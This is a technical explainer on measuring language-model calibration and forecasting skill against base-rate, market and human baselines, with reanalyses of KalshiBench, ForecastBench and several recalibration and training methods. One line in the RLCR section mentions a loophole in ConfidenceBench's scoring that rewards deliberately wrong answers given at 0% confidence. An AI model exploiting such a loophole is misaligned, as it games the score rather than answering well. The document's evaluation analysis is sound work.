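The models on ConfidenceBench differed in accuracy, so each had its own base-rate floor. In forecasting, a model gives the probability that an event will happen, and its forecast doesn't affect the outcome. The base rate, which is the share of events that happen, is therefore the same for every model tested on the same questions, so the Brier score and the skill score always rank those models the same way.

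A forecast can also be written as an answer with a confidence. A 30% probability of "yes" is equivalent to the answer "no" with 70% confidence, and both forms have the same squared error. But the evaluator has to know which of the two numbers the model gave.

### Five models and 300 markets

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, introduced KalshiBench, a test made up of 1,531 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people bet on future events. Nel tested five models on a random sample of 300 questions that resolved in October and November 2025, after all the models' stated training cutoffs. The answer was "yes" for 40% of these 300, so always forecasting 40% would give a Brier score of 0.24.

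| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 0.227 | +0.057 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | 0.339 | −0.407 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | 0.346 | −0.437 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | 0.347 | −0.446 |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 65.3% | 0.395 | 0.433 | −0.799 |

Of the five models, only Claude Opus 4.5 scored better than a constant forecast of the base rate. Nel concludes that the other four models' probabilities were worse than uninformed guessing. Nel also concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, because GPT-5.2 reasoned the most and had the worst scores.

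### Which event was the confidence about?

GPT-5.2's Brier score of 0.433 is suspiciously bad. The model got 34.7% of the questions wrong, so it would have scored 0.347 if it had assigned 100% confidence to every answer. Ordinary overconfidence can't easily explain a score worse than that.

A likely explanation is that the prompt used "confidence" in two senses. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" and then give a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer is "yes". The next line was an instruction to be calibrated, so that when the model is 70% confident it is correct about 70% of the time. This describes confidence in the model's own answer, which is a different number when the model answers "no".

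Suppose a model is 80% sure that an event won't happen. It should answer "no" and write 20. If it writes 80 instead, the scoring treats this as an 80% forecast that the event will happen. When the event doesn't happen, the model was right, but its penalty is 0.64 instead of 0.04.

The paper's tables suggest that GPT-5.2 almost always reported its confidence in its own answer rather than the probability of "yes". The paper does not make this check, and the rest of this subsection is calculated or inferred from its published figures. GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions, but only one of its confidences was below 50%. If the confidences were probabilities of "yes", the model contradicted its own answer at least 230 times.

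The outcomes also suggest that GPT-5.2's numbers were its confidence in its answer rather than the probability of "yes". About 48% of the events happened when the number was between 60 and 80, but only 34% happened when it was above 90. This drop would be strange for a probability of "yes", but it makes sense if the model was most confident when it answered "no".

The 34% appears to be the share of events that happened, though Nel reads it as GPT-5.2's accuracy at that level of confidence and calls the gap catastrophic. The "accuracy" figures for GPT-5.2's ten confidence bins add up to 121 of 300 questions, which is the number of events that happened, whereas the model answered 196 questions correctly. Another table in the paper shows that GPT-5.2 was wrong on 27.7% of its answers above 90% confidence. The model is still overconfident, but its error rate is far below the 66% that Nel's reading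 implies.

The same count shows a partial mismatch in three other models:

| | "No" answers | Confidences below 50% | Published skill | Recalculated skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | +0.06 | +0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | −0.41 | +0.08 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | −0.45 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | −0.80 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | −0.44 | −0.08 |

Claude seems to have followed the instruction nearly always, and it is the only model with a positive published score. GPT-5.2 apparently used the wrong reading throughout, and the other models seem to have switched between the two readings.

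The last column uses m, the larger of c and 1 − c, as the model's confidence in its own answer. "No" with 20 and "no" with 80 then both mean 80% confidence in "no". This works under either reading of the prompt if the model always picks the side it thinks more likely. Nel's average confidences, such as 80.1% for GPT-5.2, match this calculation, so the paper apparently used m in one table and c in another.

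With a for accuracy, M for the mean of m, and W for its mean on wrong answers, the Brier score is

mean of m² − 2(M − (1 − a)W) + a

For GPT-5.2, this is 0.662 − 2 × 0.534 + 0.653 = 0.247, just above the floor. The results are approximate because the mean of m² must be estimated from bin averages.

After the correction, every model scores close to the base rate, and 300 questions are too few to tell reliably which models beat it. Their small advantages come mostly from correctly predicting yes or no. If each model were instead compared with a constant confidence equal to its own accuracy, as for ConfidenceBench, only DeepSeek-V3.2 would still have positive skill.

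Forecasting a separate constant probability for each of the 13 question categories would score 0.224, because the share of "yes" outcomes differed between categories (for example, 60% for companies and 21% for elections). Claude's published score of 0.227 is slightly worse, and its recalculated score of about 0.217 is slightly better. But chance alone would lower the score when 13 constants are fitted to 300 outcomes, and this probably accounts for more than half of the difference between 0.224 and the 0.24 that a single constant would score.

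The models are also still overconfident after the correction. GPT-5.2's average confidence in its answers was 15 percentage points above its accuracy, compared with 16 for Qwen3, 12 for Kimi-K2, 9 for DeepSeek and 4 or 5 for Claude. GPT-5.2 no longer stands out, which removes most of the support for the claim that extended reasoning damages calibration. Comparing models from different companies also could not isolate the effect of reasoning.

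In January 2026 the paper's public record still listed only Nel's original version of 17 December 2025, and there does not seem to be a published correction. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) cites KalshiBench's headline result as evidence that frontier models are mostly worse than the base rate.

A score far below that of a constant prediction can be real, as Spiess and colleagues' token scores on program repair were, but it should always prompt a check of what the model was asked and what it seems to have answered. Here it would have been enough to check whether the Brier score exceeds the model's error rate and whether the number of "no" answers roughly matches the number of confidences below 50%.

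### Asking only for a probability

Li and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by asking only for the probability. They gave six models the text of 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, without search results or prices. The table gives the results for the questions that resolved after June 2025, about half of the total. Skill is calculated from the published scores.

| | Brier score | Base-rate floor | Skill |
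|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.216 | +0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 | +0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.210 | 0.216 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.234 | 0.216 | −0.08 |

All four Claude models clearly beat the base rate, Qwen2.5-32B is indistinguishable from it, and Qwen2.5-7B is clearly worse. Li and colleagues describe the Claude models' advantage as practically marginal, which may be too harsh given that the models saw only the question. In Murphy's decomposition, Claude Opus had a resolution of 0.034 and a reliability of 0.012, so miscalibration offset about a third of its gain from distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

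Sonnet 4.6 has a stated training cutoff of January 2026, so its training data may include the outcomes of about 480 of the roughly 1,150 questions it answered. Its result therefore needs more caution, although it did no better than Sonnet 4.5, which is some evidence that it was not simply reproducing memorized outcomes.

### When common and rare events share an average

A set of forecasting questions can mix events that are about as likely as not with events that rarely happen. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* how this distorts the average Brier score. In their example, half the questions have a base rate of 50% and the other half 5%. Someone who simply predicts each half's base rate scores 0.25 on the first half and 0.0475 on the second, or about 0.149 overall.

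| | 50% questions | 5% questions | Average Brier score | Average of the two skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rates | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 | 0 |
| Perfect on the rare events | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Somewhat better on the coin-flips | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 | 0.20 |

Predicting the rare events perfectly lowers the average by only 0.024, while predicting the coin-flips moderately better lowers it by 0.05. The last column, which is not in their paper, shows the average of skill scores calculated separately for each half, as Hamill and Juras suggest for weather forecasts, and this reverses the ranking.

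The better ranking depends on how the forecasts will be used. The Brier score treats an error of a given size the same on every question, so it suits someone placing equal bets on all of them but is a poor guide for someone who mainly wants warnings of rare disasters. The averaged skill gives rare events more influence but is much noisier, because 50 questions with a 5% base rate contain only two or three events.

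Pooling creates skill here too, as in Hamill and Juras's example of two islands. A forecaster who knew only which half of the mixture each question came from would have a skill of 0.25 measured against the overall base rate of 27.5%.

Paleka and colleagues also give an example of a calibrated forecast that is less useful than a miscalibrated one. If 100 cardinals could become pope, giving each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A forecast that gives 10% to each of five favourites and about 0.5% to each of the rest has a worse ECE if one of the favourites wins, but its Brier score is about 14% lower.

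### Market prices as a reference

Market prices often provide a better forecast than the base rate. If a contract that pays one dollar for "yes" trades at 36 cents, the market's forecast is roughly 36%. A model can beat the base rate with common knowledge, but to beat the market price it has to add to what traders already know.

A market baseline depends on the date of the price used. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) uses two prices from the prediction site Manifold. The final price reflects news right up to the outcome, which a model without search could not have seen, so the study treats it as an upper bound on what the human crowd could do. The last price before the model's training cutoff is the fairer reference. If a market had no bets by then, the study uses its opening probability, which is 50% by default, so the reference for these questions may contain no market information.

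ForecastBench, a continually updated benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, builds the price into its scores. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar sites. Entrants to its main leaderboard may use search and other tools, and the question data include a market price from ten days before forecasts are due. On these questions, the benchmark takes an entrant's Brier score, subtracts the score of the market price on the due date, and adds back the market's average score over all questions. It then converts the result B into an index:

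Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √B)

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score an entrant would get by copying the price it was shown. The figures below are for market questions in August 2026.

| | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Market price on the due date | 72.3 |
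| Superforecasters (median) | 75.6 |
| Cassi, the best-placed AI system | 76.6 |

The benchmark's own models scored about 16 points higher when they saw the market price, but they would have done better still by repeating it. Comparing a score of 68 only with the uninformed score of 50 hides this shortfall.

Dominus found that 442 of the 527 entrants with enough resolved questions were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) beat the market in uncorrected tests, and these results carry some weight because others had singled out both before the analysis. The comparison is slightly unfair to entrants who relied on the supplied price, because the due-date price reflects ten more days of news. On the 3,175 questions with both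 prices, the older price had a Brier score of 0.084 and the newer one 0.077.

Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the leaderboard, describes a score of 50 on this index as an uninformed guess. Always forecasting 50% gives that score, but always forecasting the base rate can give a higher one. If 10% of events happened, always forecasting 10% would give a Brier score of 0.09, which converts to an index of 70.

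Market prices can also leak into forecasts. Paleka and colleagues point out that people's forecasts may appear in a model's training data or search results, so a model that matches the crowd may only be copying it. They suggest giving the model the market price and measuring how much its forecasts improve on that price.

Other benchmarks measure the improvement over a simpler AI system. *Hindcast* (2026) replays past markets and compares an agent that can search old documents to a single model call without search. This comparison shows whether searching helped, but not whether the agent beats the base rate.

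### Human forecasters as a moving reference

In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* names systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. It also acknowledges that the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on statistical adjustment for the difficulty of different questions. A new human round was due in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays frozen. (The company sells superforecasters' predictions.)

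The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and bots compete in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The difference was far from significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. A team of all 274 bots still lost by 12 points, so the result depends heavily on which bots are in the team.

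Human performance is no longer an upper limit either. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. A human reference helps someone choose between a person and a model, but it has to be recent, and the people have to answer the same questions as the model.

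### Skill scores with a different zero

A positive "Brier skill score" does not always mean that a forecaster beat the base rate. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FUTURESIM*, tested AI agents on 330 questions about news events from January to March 2026. The questions have no answer options, so an agent has to name the possible outcomes itself and give each a probability. The score for a question is

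1 − Σ (probability of outcome − 1 if it is the true outcome, 0 otherwise)²

where the sum includes the true outcome even if the agent didn't name it. Full confidence in the right outcome gets 1, full confidence in a wrong one gets −1, and naming no outcome gets 0.

This zero is easier to beat than the base rate. Suppose an agent names one outcome per question, is right a fraction a of the time, and always gives the same probability p. Its expected score is

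a(2p − p²) − (1 − a)p² = 2ap − p²

which is highest at p = a, where it equals a². An agent that is right 25% of the time and always says 25% therefore scores +0.06, although its confidence contains no information about which answers are right. The score turns negative only when p is more than twice the accuracy.

GPT-5.5 was the best agent, with 25% accuracy and a positive score. The open-weight models had negative scores in their standard set-ups, so they would have done better by making no predictions. That baseline is easier to beat than the base rate, so a negative score is a worse result than failing to beat the base rate, and a positive score is less impressive than beating it.

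### Beating a constant as a condition set in advance

*Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (Żatuchin, 2026) fixed its pass condition before the data were collected, whereas researchers usually choose a baseline and interpret the result afterwards. The study forecasts whether Gemini 3.1 Pro will mention a particular brand when asked to recommend software. The forecasts come from simple formulas based on the model's earlier answers, not from a confidence stated by a language model. Żatuchin works for a company that monitors such mentions.

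To pass, the main forecast had to beat three references on both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, another proper score: a constant 0.5, the overall share of mentions in earlier answers, and each brand's own earlier rate. The second of these is a transferred constant. In the first round of new answers, the Brier scores were:

| | Brier score | Skill of the main forecast against it |
|---|---|---|
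| Constant 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.76 |
| Overall share of mentions | 0.236 | 0.75 |
| Each brand's earlier rate | 0.113 | 0.47 |
| Main forecast (each brand's history on each question) | 0.060 | |

The forecasts passed in all four rounds for which Żatuchin had set the condition, up to 52 days after the first answers. Beating the two constants was easy because some brands appear far more often than others, so most of the test's value lies in the brand rates. In the second round, a simpler forecast, which used the brand's mention rate on the same question, limited to the range 5% to 95%, scored 0.026 against 0.059 for the main forecast. Żatuchin recommends question-level history as the baseline for future methods, which would make the next pass condition much stricter than beating a constant.

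## Recalibration and training: has a method learned more than the average?

A developer who has marked some of a model's answers as right or wrong can use them to correct its confidence scores or train the model to state better ones. Papers often report the result as a fall in ECE. But giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's average accuracy already achieves an ECE of zero, so the method may have learned only that average.

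### Three ways to correct a score

The standard corrections replace each confidence c with a new value g(c), fitted on marked answers. Two of them use log-odds, logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), which are zero at c = 0.5 and positive above it.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number T and converts the result back to a probability. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.9 (log-odds 2.20) becomes 0.75 (log-odds 1.10), and a confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.55.

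Platt scaling usually takes the log-odds of a confidence, multiplies them by a slope α, adds a shift β and converts the result back to a probability. With α = 0.5 and β = −1, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.52 and 0.6 becomes 0.31. Spiess and colleagues applied Platt scaling to ln p instead of the log-odds.

Isotonic regression sorts the answers by confidence and merges neighbouring groups wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises, instead of fitting a fixed formula. Each group's accuracy then becomes its corrected confidence. Suppose four equally large groups have confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and accuracies of 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. Accuracy falls between the first two groups, so they merge, and the corrected confidences are 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

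Each method can end up giving every answer the same confidence. Temperature scaling moves every confidence towards 0.5 as T grows. Platt scaling with α = 0 gives every answer the confidence 1 / (1 + exp(−β)), and the best β makes this equal to the accuracy on the marked answers. Isotonic regression merges all the answers into one group if accuracy falls steadily as confidence rises. A score unrelated to correctness ends up nearly constant after recalibration, as in the bucket collapse of the code studies, and its ECE is then the difference in accuracy between the marked answers and the test answers.

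None of this improves the ranking of the answers. If g is strictly increasing, it preserves the order of the confidences and any ties between them. AUROC depends only on that order and those ties, so it can't change. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and Platt scaling is if α is positive. Isotonic regression creates new ties, which can move AUROC slightly in either direction.

### Low ECE with almost no signal

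*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, which contains school science questions, and stated a confidence with each answer. Shen fitted the corrections on 200 questions from each set and evaluated them on the rest. The table shows four of the 22 combinations of model and question set.

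| | Accuracy | ECE, raw | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, ARC | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.168 | 0.022 | 0.522 |
| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.655 |

Platt scaling reduced the first model's ECE on ARC from 0.497 to 0.022, although its confidence, judged by AUROC, is almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Shen does not include a constant predictor for comparison, but one that always gave the model's accuracy, as measured on 200 questions, would typically have an ECE of about 0.03 on the test questions. Learning the average is therefore enough to explain the whole improvement.

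Temperature scaling did much worse because it can't move a confidence from one side of 0.5 to the other. If a model is right 22.4% of the time and every stated confidence is above 0.5, its ECE stays above 0.276 at any temperature. Eight of the 22 combinations came within one percentage point of this kind of limit. Isotonic regression reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence values to about five, and in the worst cases to a single value.

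Shen also tested whether the corrected scores could support decisions. A model could answer without human review only when its confidence was above a threshold, and the 200 marked questions had to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 20% above that threshold. Only three combinations passed. Two were Qwen models on ARC that answered nearly everything and would have met the limit without a threshold. The confidence scores clearly helped only in the third, Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, where the model answered 43.6% of the questions with an error rate of 14.2%, compared with 21.5% on the whole test.

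Correcting only one of two confidence scores can also affect a comparison between them. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a temperature for the token scores on 1,000 separate questions but used verbalised confidence as stated. When they repeated the analysis after correcting verbalised confidence with isotonic regression, their conclusions held. In all four models, verbalised confidence helped to predict when the model would decline to answer, even after they accounted for the token score. This finding therefore did not depend on the scale of the stated numbers. Verbalised confidence was weaker than the token score at identifying correct answers, and the repeated analysis doesn't show that the correction improved it.

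They also state that temperature scaling leaves AUROC unchanged. This is always true for a single confidence value, but AUROC can change when the temperature applies to all four options of a multiple-choice question. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 to the options of one question, and 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01 to those of another. With T = 4, the top probabilities become 0.32 and 0.36, so the second question now has the higher confidence.

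### Beating random numbers is too easy

In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), Yang, Wu and colleagues asked how well a model can predict its chance of answering a question correctly before it answers. They sampled 100 answers to each question and used the share that were correct, μᵢ, as the target. The Brier score is then the average of (sᵢ − μᵢ)², where sᵢ is the confidence for question i.

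They compared several methods with confidences drawn at random between 0 and 1. A random number s in this range has a mean of 1/2, and its square has a mean of 1/3, so the expected error on one question is 1/3 − μᵢ + μᵢ². Averaging over the questions gives

random baseline = 1/3 − μ + μ² + σ²

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the μᵢ. A constant confidence of μ scores just σ². (The usual floor of μ(1 − μ) doesn't apply because the target is a success rate and not a single right or wrong answer.) The random baseline is therefore worse than the constant by

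1/3 − μ + μ² = (μ − 1/2)² + 1/12

which is at least 0.083. A method can beat the random baseline by a wide margin and still lose to the constant.

For example, the open model Olmo-3-7B had a μ of 0.9331 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the gap is 0.4331² + 0.0833 = 0.271. The random baseline scored 0.3119, which leaves about 0.041 for σ².

| Olmo-3-7B on GSM8K | Brier score | Skill against the constant |
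|---|---|---|
| Random confidences | 0.3119 | −6.6 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.0444 | −0.08 |
| Constant at μ (calculated) | about 0.041 | 0 |
| Verbalised, after isotonic regression | 0.0397 | +0.03 |
| Linear probe | 0.0364 | +0.11 |

The probe predicts μᵢ from the model's internal activity after the model processes the question. On this estimate, verbalised confidence does slightly worse than the constant and the probe does slightly better, though both do far better than random numbers.

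The margins are too small to support a firm conclusion. The reported random baseline seems to come from random draws rather than the formula, since under the formula Olmo's figures for SimpleQA would imply a negative variance. With GSM8K's 1,319 questions, random variation in the draws typically shifts the estimate of σ² by about 0.008, which is more than either margin.

For two harder sets of mathematics problems, we can estimate σ² a second way, because Yang, Wu and colleagues also tested a predictor whose confidence is 1 if one sampled answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Its expected error is the average of μᵢ(1 − μᵢ), and subtracting this from μ(1 − μ) gives σ². The two estimates differ by at most about 0.01. The constant's scores below use the second estimate.

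| Brier score | Constant at μ (calculated) | Verbalised | Verbalised, isotonic | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 0.055 | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.037 |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME | 0.153 | 0.213 | 0.154 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.087 | 0.098 | 0.082 | 0.047 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 0.114 | 0.409 | 0.133 | 0.058 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| gpt-oss-20b, AIME | 0.107 | 0.058 | 0.055 | 0.097 |

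Verbalised confidence beats the constant in only one of the six rows. The probe beats it in five, and by a wide margin for Olmo and Qwen. Isotonic regression brings most of the poor verbalised scores close to the constant, as a correction would if it had learned little more than the average. For AIME, the correction was fitted to older competition problems, so it also carried over an average that was wrong for AIME.

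The paper tests three models on seven question sets, which makes 21 combinations. Verbalised confidence beats random numbers in 17 of them. By the same kind of calculation, it beats the constant in about five, all with gpt-oss-20b, though a few are too close to call.

The effect of the average is clearest on SimpleQA. Olmo was right only 1.9% of the time, and isotonic regression cut the Brier score of its verbalised confidence from 0.274 to 0.014. Always reporting 1.9% would score σ², which is at most μ(1 − μ), or 0.019. This would achieve at least 98% of the improvement without looking at the questions.

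Yang, Wu and colleagues write that any useful method should beat the random baseline, but their conclusion that isotonic regression improves verbalised confidence also requires comparison with a baseline that always gives the same confidence. Their finding that gpt-oss-20b does well with verbalised confidence is better supported, since the rank correlation between its stated confidence and its success rate was 0.67 on TriviaQA and 0.72 on AIME. For Olmo on GSM8K, the correlation was 0.13.

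### Rewarding a model for honest confidence

Developers can also train the model itself. One method, which Damani and colleagues call RLCR, uses reinforcement learning with the reward

z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p². The first term closes the loophole in ConfidenceBench's scoring, since a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns nothing.

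A model that always states its overall accuracy a gets an average reward of a². If it instead states its probability p of being correct on each question, its average reward is a² plus the variance of p. Distinguishing between questions therefore raises the reward, but learning the average can raise it more. For example, a model that is right 65% of the time and always states 95% gets an average reward of 0.33. Switching to a constant 65% raises this to 0.42. If p has a standard deviation of 0.2, stating it exactly for every question adds only another 0.04.

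Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a further obstacle. Before this training, three open reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and even their wrong answers mostly came with high confidence. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model actually writes. If πᵢ is the probability that the model writes a certain confidence value, the pressure on that value is

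πᵢ × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

so a value that the model hardly ever uses hardly changes. They prove that if one value has a probability of 99%, the pressures on all the values add up to at most 0.02. Sampling several responses helps only a little. A value with a probability of 1% turns up in a group of eight responses only about 8% of the time.

Training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with three rewards of this kind reduced ECE from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but it also reduced AUROC from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The models were learning to match their confidence to their average accuracy while getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. After RLCR training, accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on the hard MinervaMath problems than on MATH-500, but average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

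### CalibSFT: practising the whole range first

Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage of supervised training, CalibSFT, before the reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and q is the share of right answers.
2. Each response gets the confidence target 0.5q + 0.5z. If q is 0.6, right answers get 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, which still averages to 0.6.
3. Every target value gets the same number of examples. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
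4. The model learns to write the target confidence after both right and wrong answers, but learns to imitate the reasoning only of the right ones.

Unlike Lin and colleagues' labels for GPT-3, these targets separate right answers from wrong ones. In a smaller test of supervised training alone, AUROC on mathematics was 0.733 with targets based only on q, 0.681 with targets based only on z, and 0.797 with an even mixture of the two.

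The training questions were all mathematical. The test used eight mathematical question sets and eight others, mostly trivia and reading comprehension. The two constants in the table are not in the paper but follow from the accuracies of the model trained with both stages.

| | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: Brier | Mathematics: AUROC | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: Brier | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
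| Original model | 0.344 | 0.332 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.452 | 0.657 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.311 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.128 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.232 | 0.713 |
| Constant 72% (accuracy on held-out training-type questions) | 0.153 | 0.223 | 0.5 | 0.292 | 0.320 | 0.5 |
| Constant at each set's base rate | 0 | 0.193 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.206 | 0.5 |

On mathematics, the full method clearly beats both constant baselines, with a skill of 0.34 against the base rates. CalibSFT has therefore taught the model more than its average accuracy, or helped it express more than that. The AUROC also supports this conclusion.

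On the other question sets, the method improves on RLCR in all three metrics but has a skill of −0.13 against the base rates. Wang and colleagues tried CalibSFT with five kinds of reward, and all five did worse than the base rates on these sets. Someone who had graded a sample of answers from each set would get a better Brier score by ignoring the stated confidences and reporting the sample's accuracy. They could also use the sample to correct the confidences, which would probably be worthwhile given the AUROC of 0.71.

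Without marked answers from the new sets, the only constant confidence available is the 72% from mathematics. CalibSFT does much better than this constant, while RLCR alone does barely better on the Brier score and slightly worse on ECE. The claim that CalibSFT generalises is therefore supported when the baseline is the constant from mathematics, but not when it is the base rate of each new set.

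Training the model to use the whole range of confidence made its calibration worse on easy questions. After CalibSFT alone, it still got about 94% of GSM8K right, but its ECE there rose from 0.034 to 0.306 because it had learned to spread out its confidence even where it was almost always right. RLCR then lowered the ECE to 0.028.

Results on the reading test DROP show why a low ECE can mislead. DCPO, one of the other reward methods, had an ECE of only 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.593. Wang and colleagues call this ECE deceptively low because the confidences cluster near the model's accuracy. With CalibSFT, AUROC rose to 0.759 and ECE to 0.136. The Brier score worsened from 0.133 to 0.165 because the loss of calibration outweighed the much better ranking. Wang and colleagues report AUROC because a constant confidence can have zero ECE, but they do not include a constant baseline in their results.

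### DINCO: checking confidence against rival answers

DINCO, the method in Wang and Stengel-Eskin's *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), spreads out saturated confidences without using answers marked right or wrong. It assumes that a model with little information about a subject tends to rate any claim it is given as likely to be true. Such a model might give 60% confidence that an actor was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confidence that he was born in 1990.

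The model first generates distractors, which are plausible alternatives to its answer, and rates each one in a separate prompt. DINCO then divides the confidence in the answer by the total confidence in the answer and distractors, or by 1 if that total is less than 1. For example, a model might be 90% confident in its answers to two questions. On the first, it gives two distractors 80% and 70%, so the total is 2.4 and the corrected confidence is 0.9 / 2.4 = 0.375. On the second, it gives both distractors 5%, so the total is 1 and the confidence stays at 0.9.

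A second, smaller model reduces the weight of distractors that repeat each other or don't contradict the answer. DINCO then averages the corrected confidence with the agreement among sampled answers.

This can change AUROC, unlike temperature or Platt scaling, because answers with the same original confidence can have different confidences afterwards. It works only if the total contains information about correctness. In a test with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the total over ten candidates was higher on average for questions the model got wrong.

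Wang and Stengel-Eskin evaluate DINCO with both ECE and AUROC. Its ECE was lower than the best alternative's by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA, 0.092 on SimpleQA and 0.055 on claims in generated biographies. With ten calls to the model, it also did better than agreement among 100 samples.

The fall in ECE would be weak evidence by itself, because DINCO's division can only lower a confidence, and lowering an overconfident model's scores usually improves ECE even if the distractors are uninformative. The evidence on ranking is more convincing. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, P(True) was so often at its maximum that any useful threshold accepted at least 24% of the wrong answers. DINCO separated right from wrong answers even among those with an original confidence of 1, which no correction based on the original confidence alone could do. To measure how much of the ECE gain comes from the distractors,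 one could divide every confidence by the same average total and compare the resulting ECE with DINCO's.
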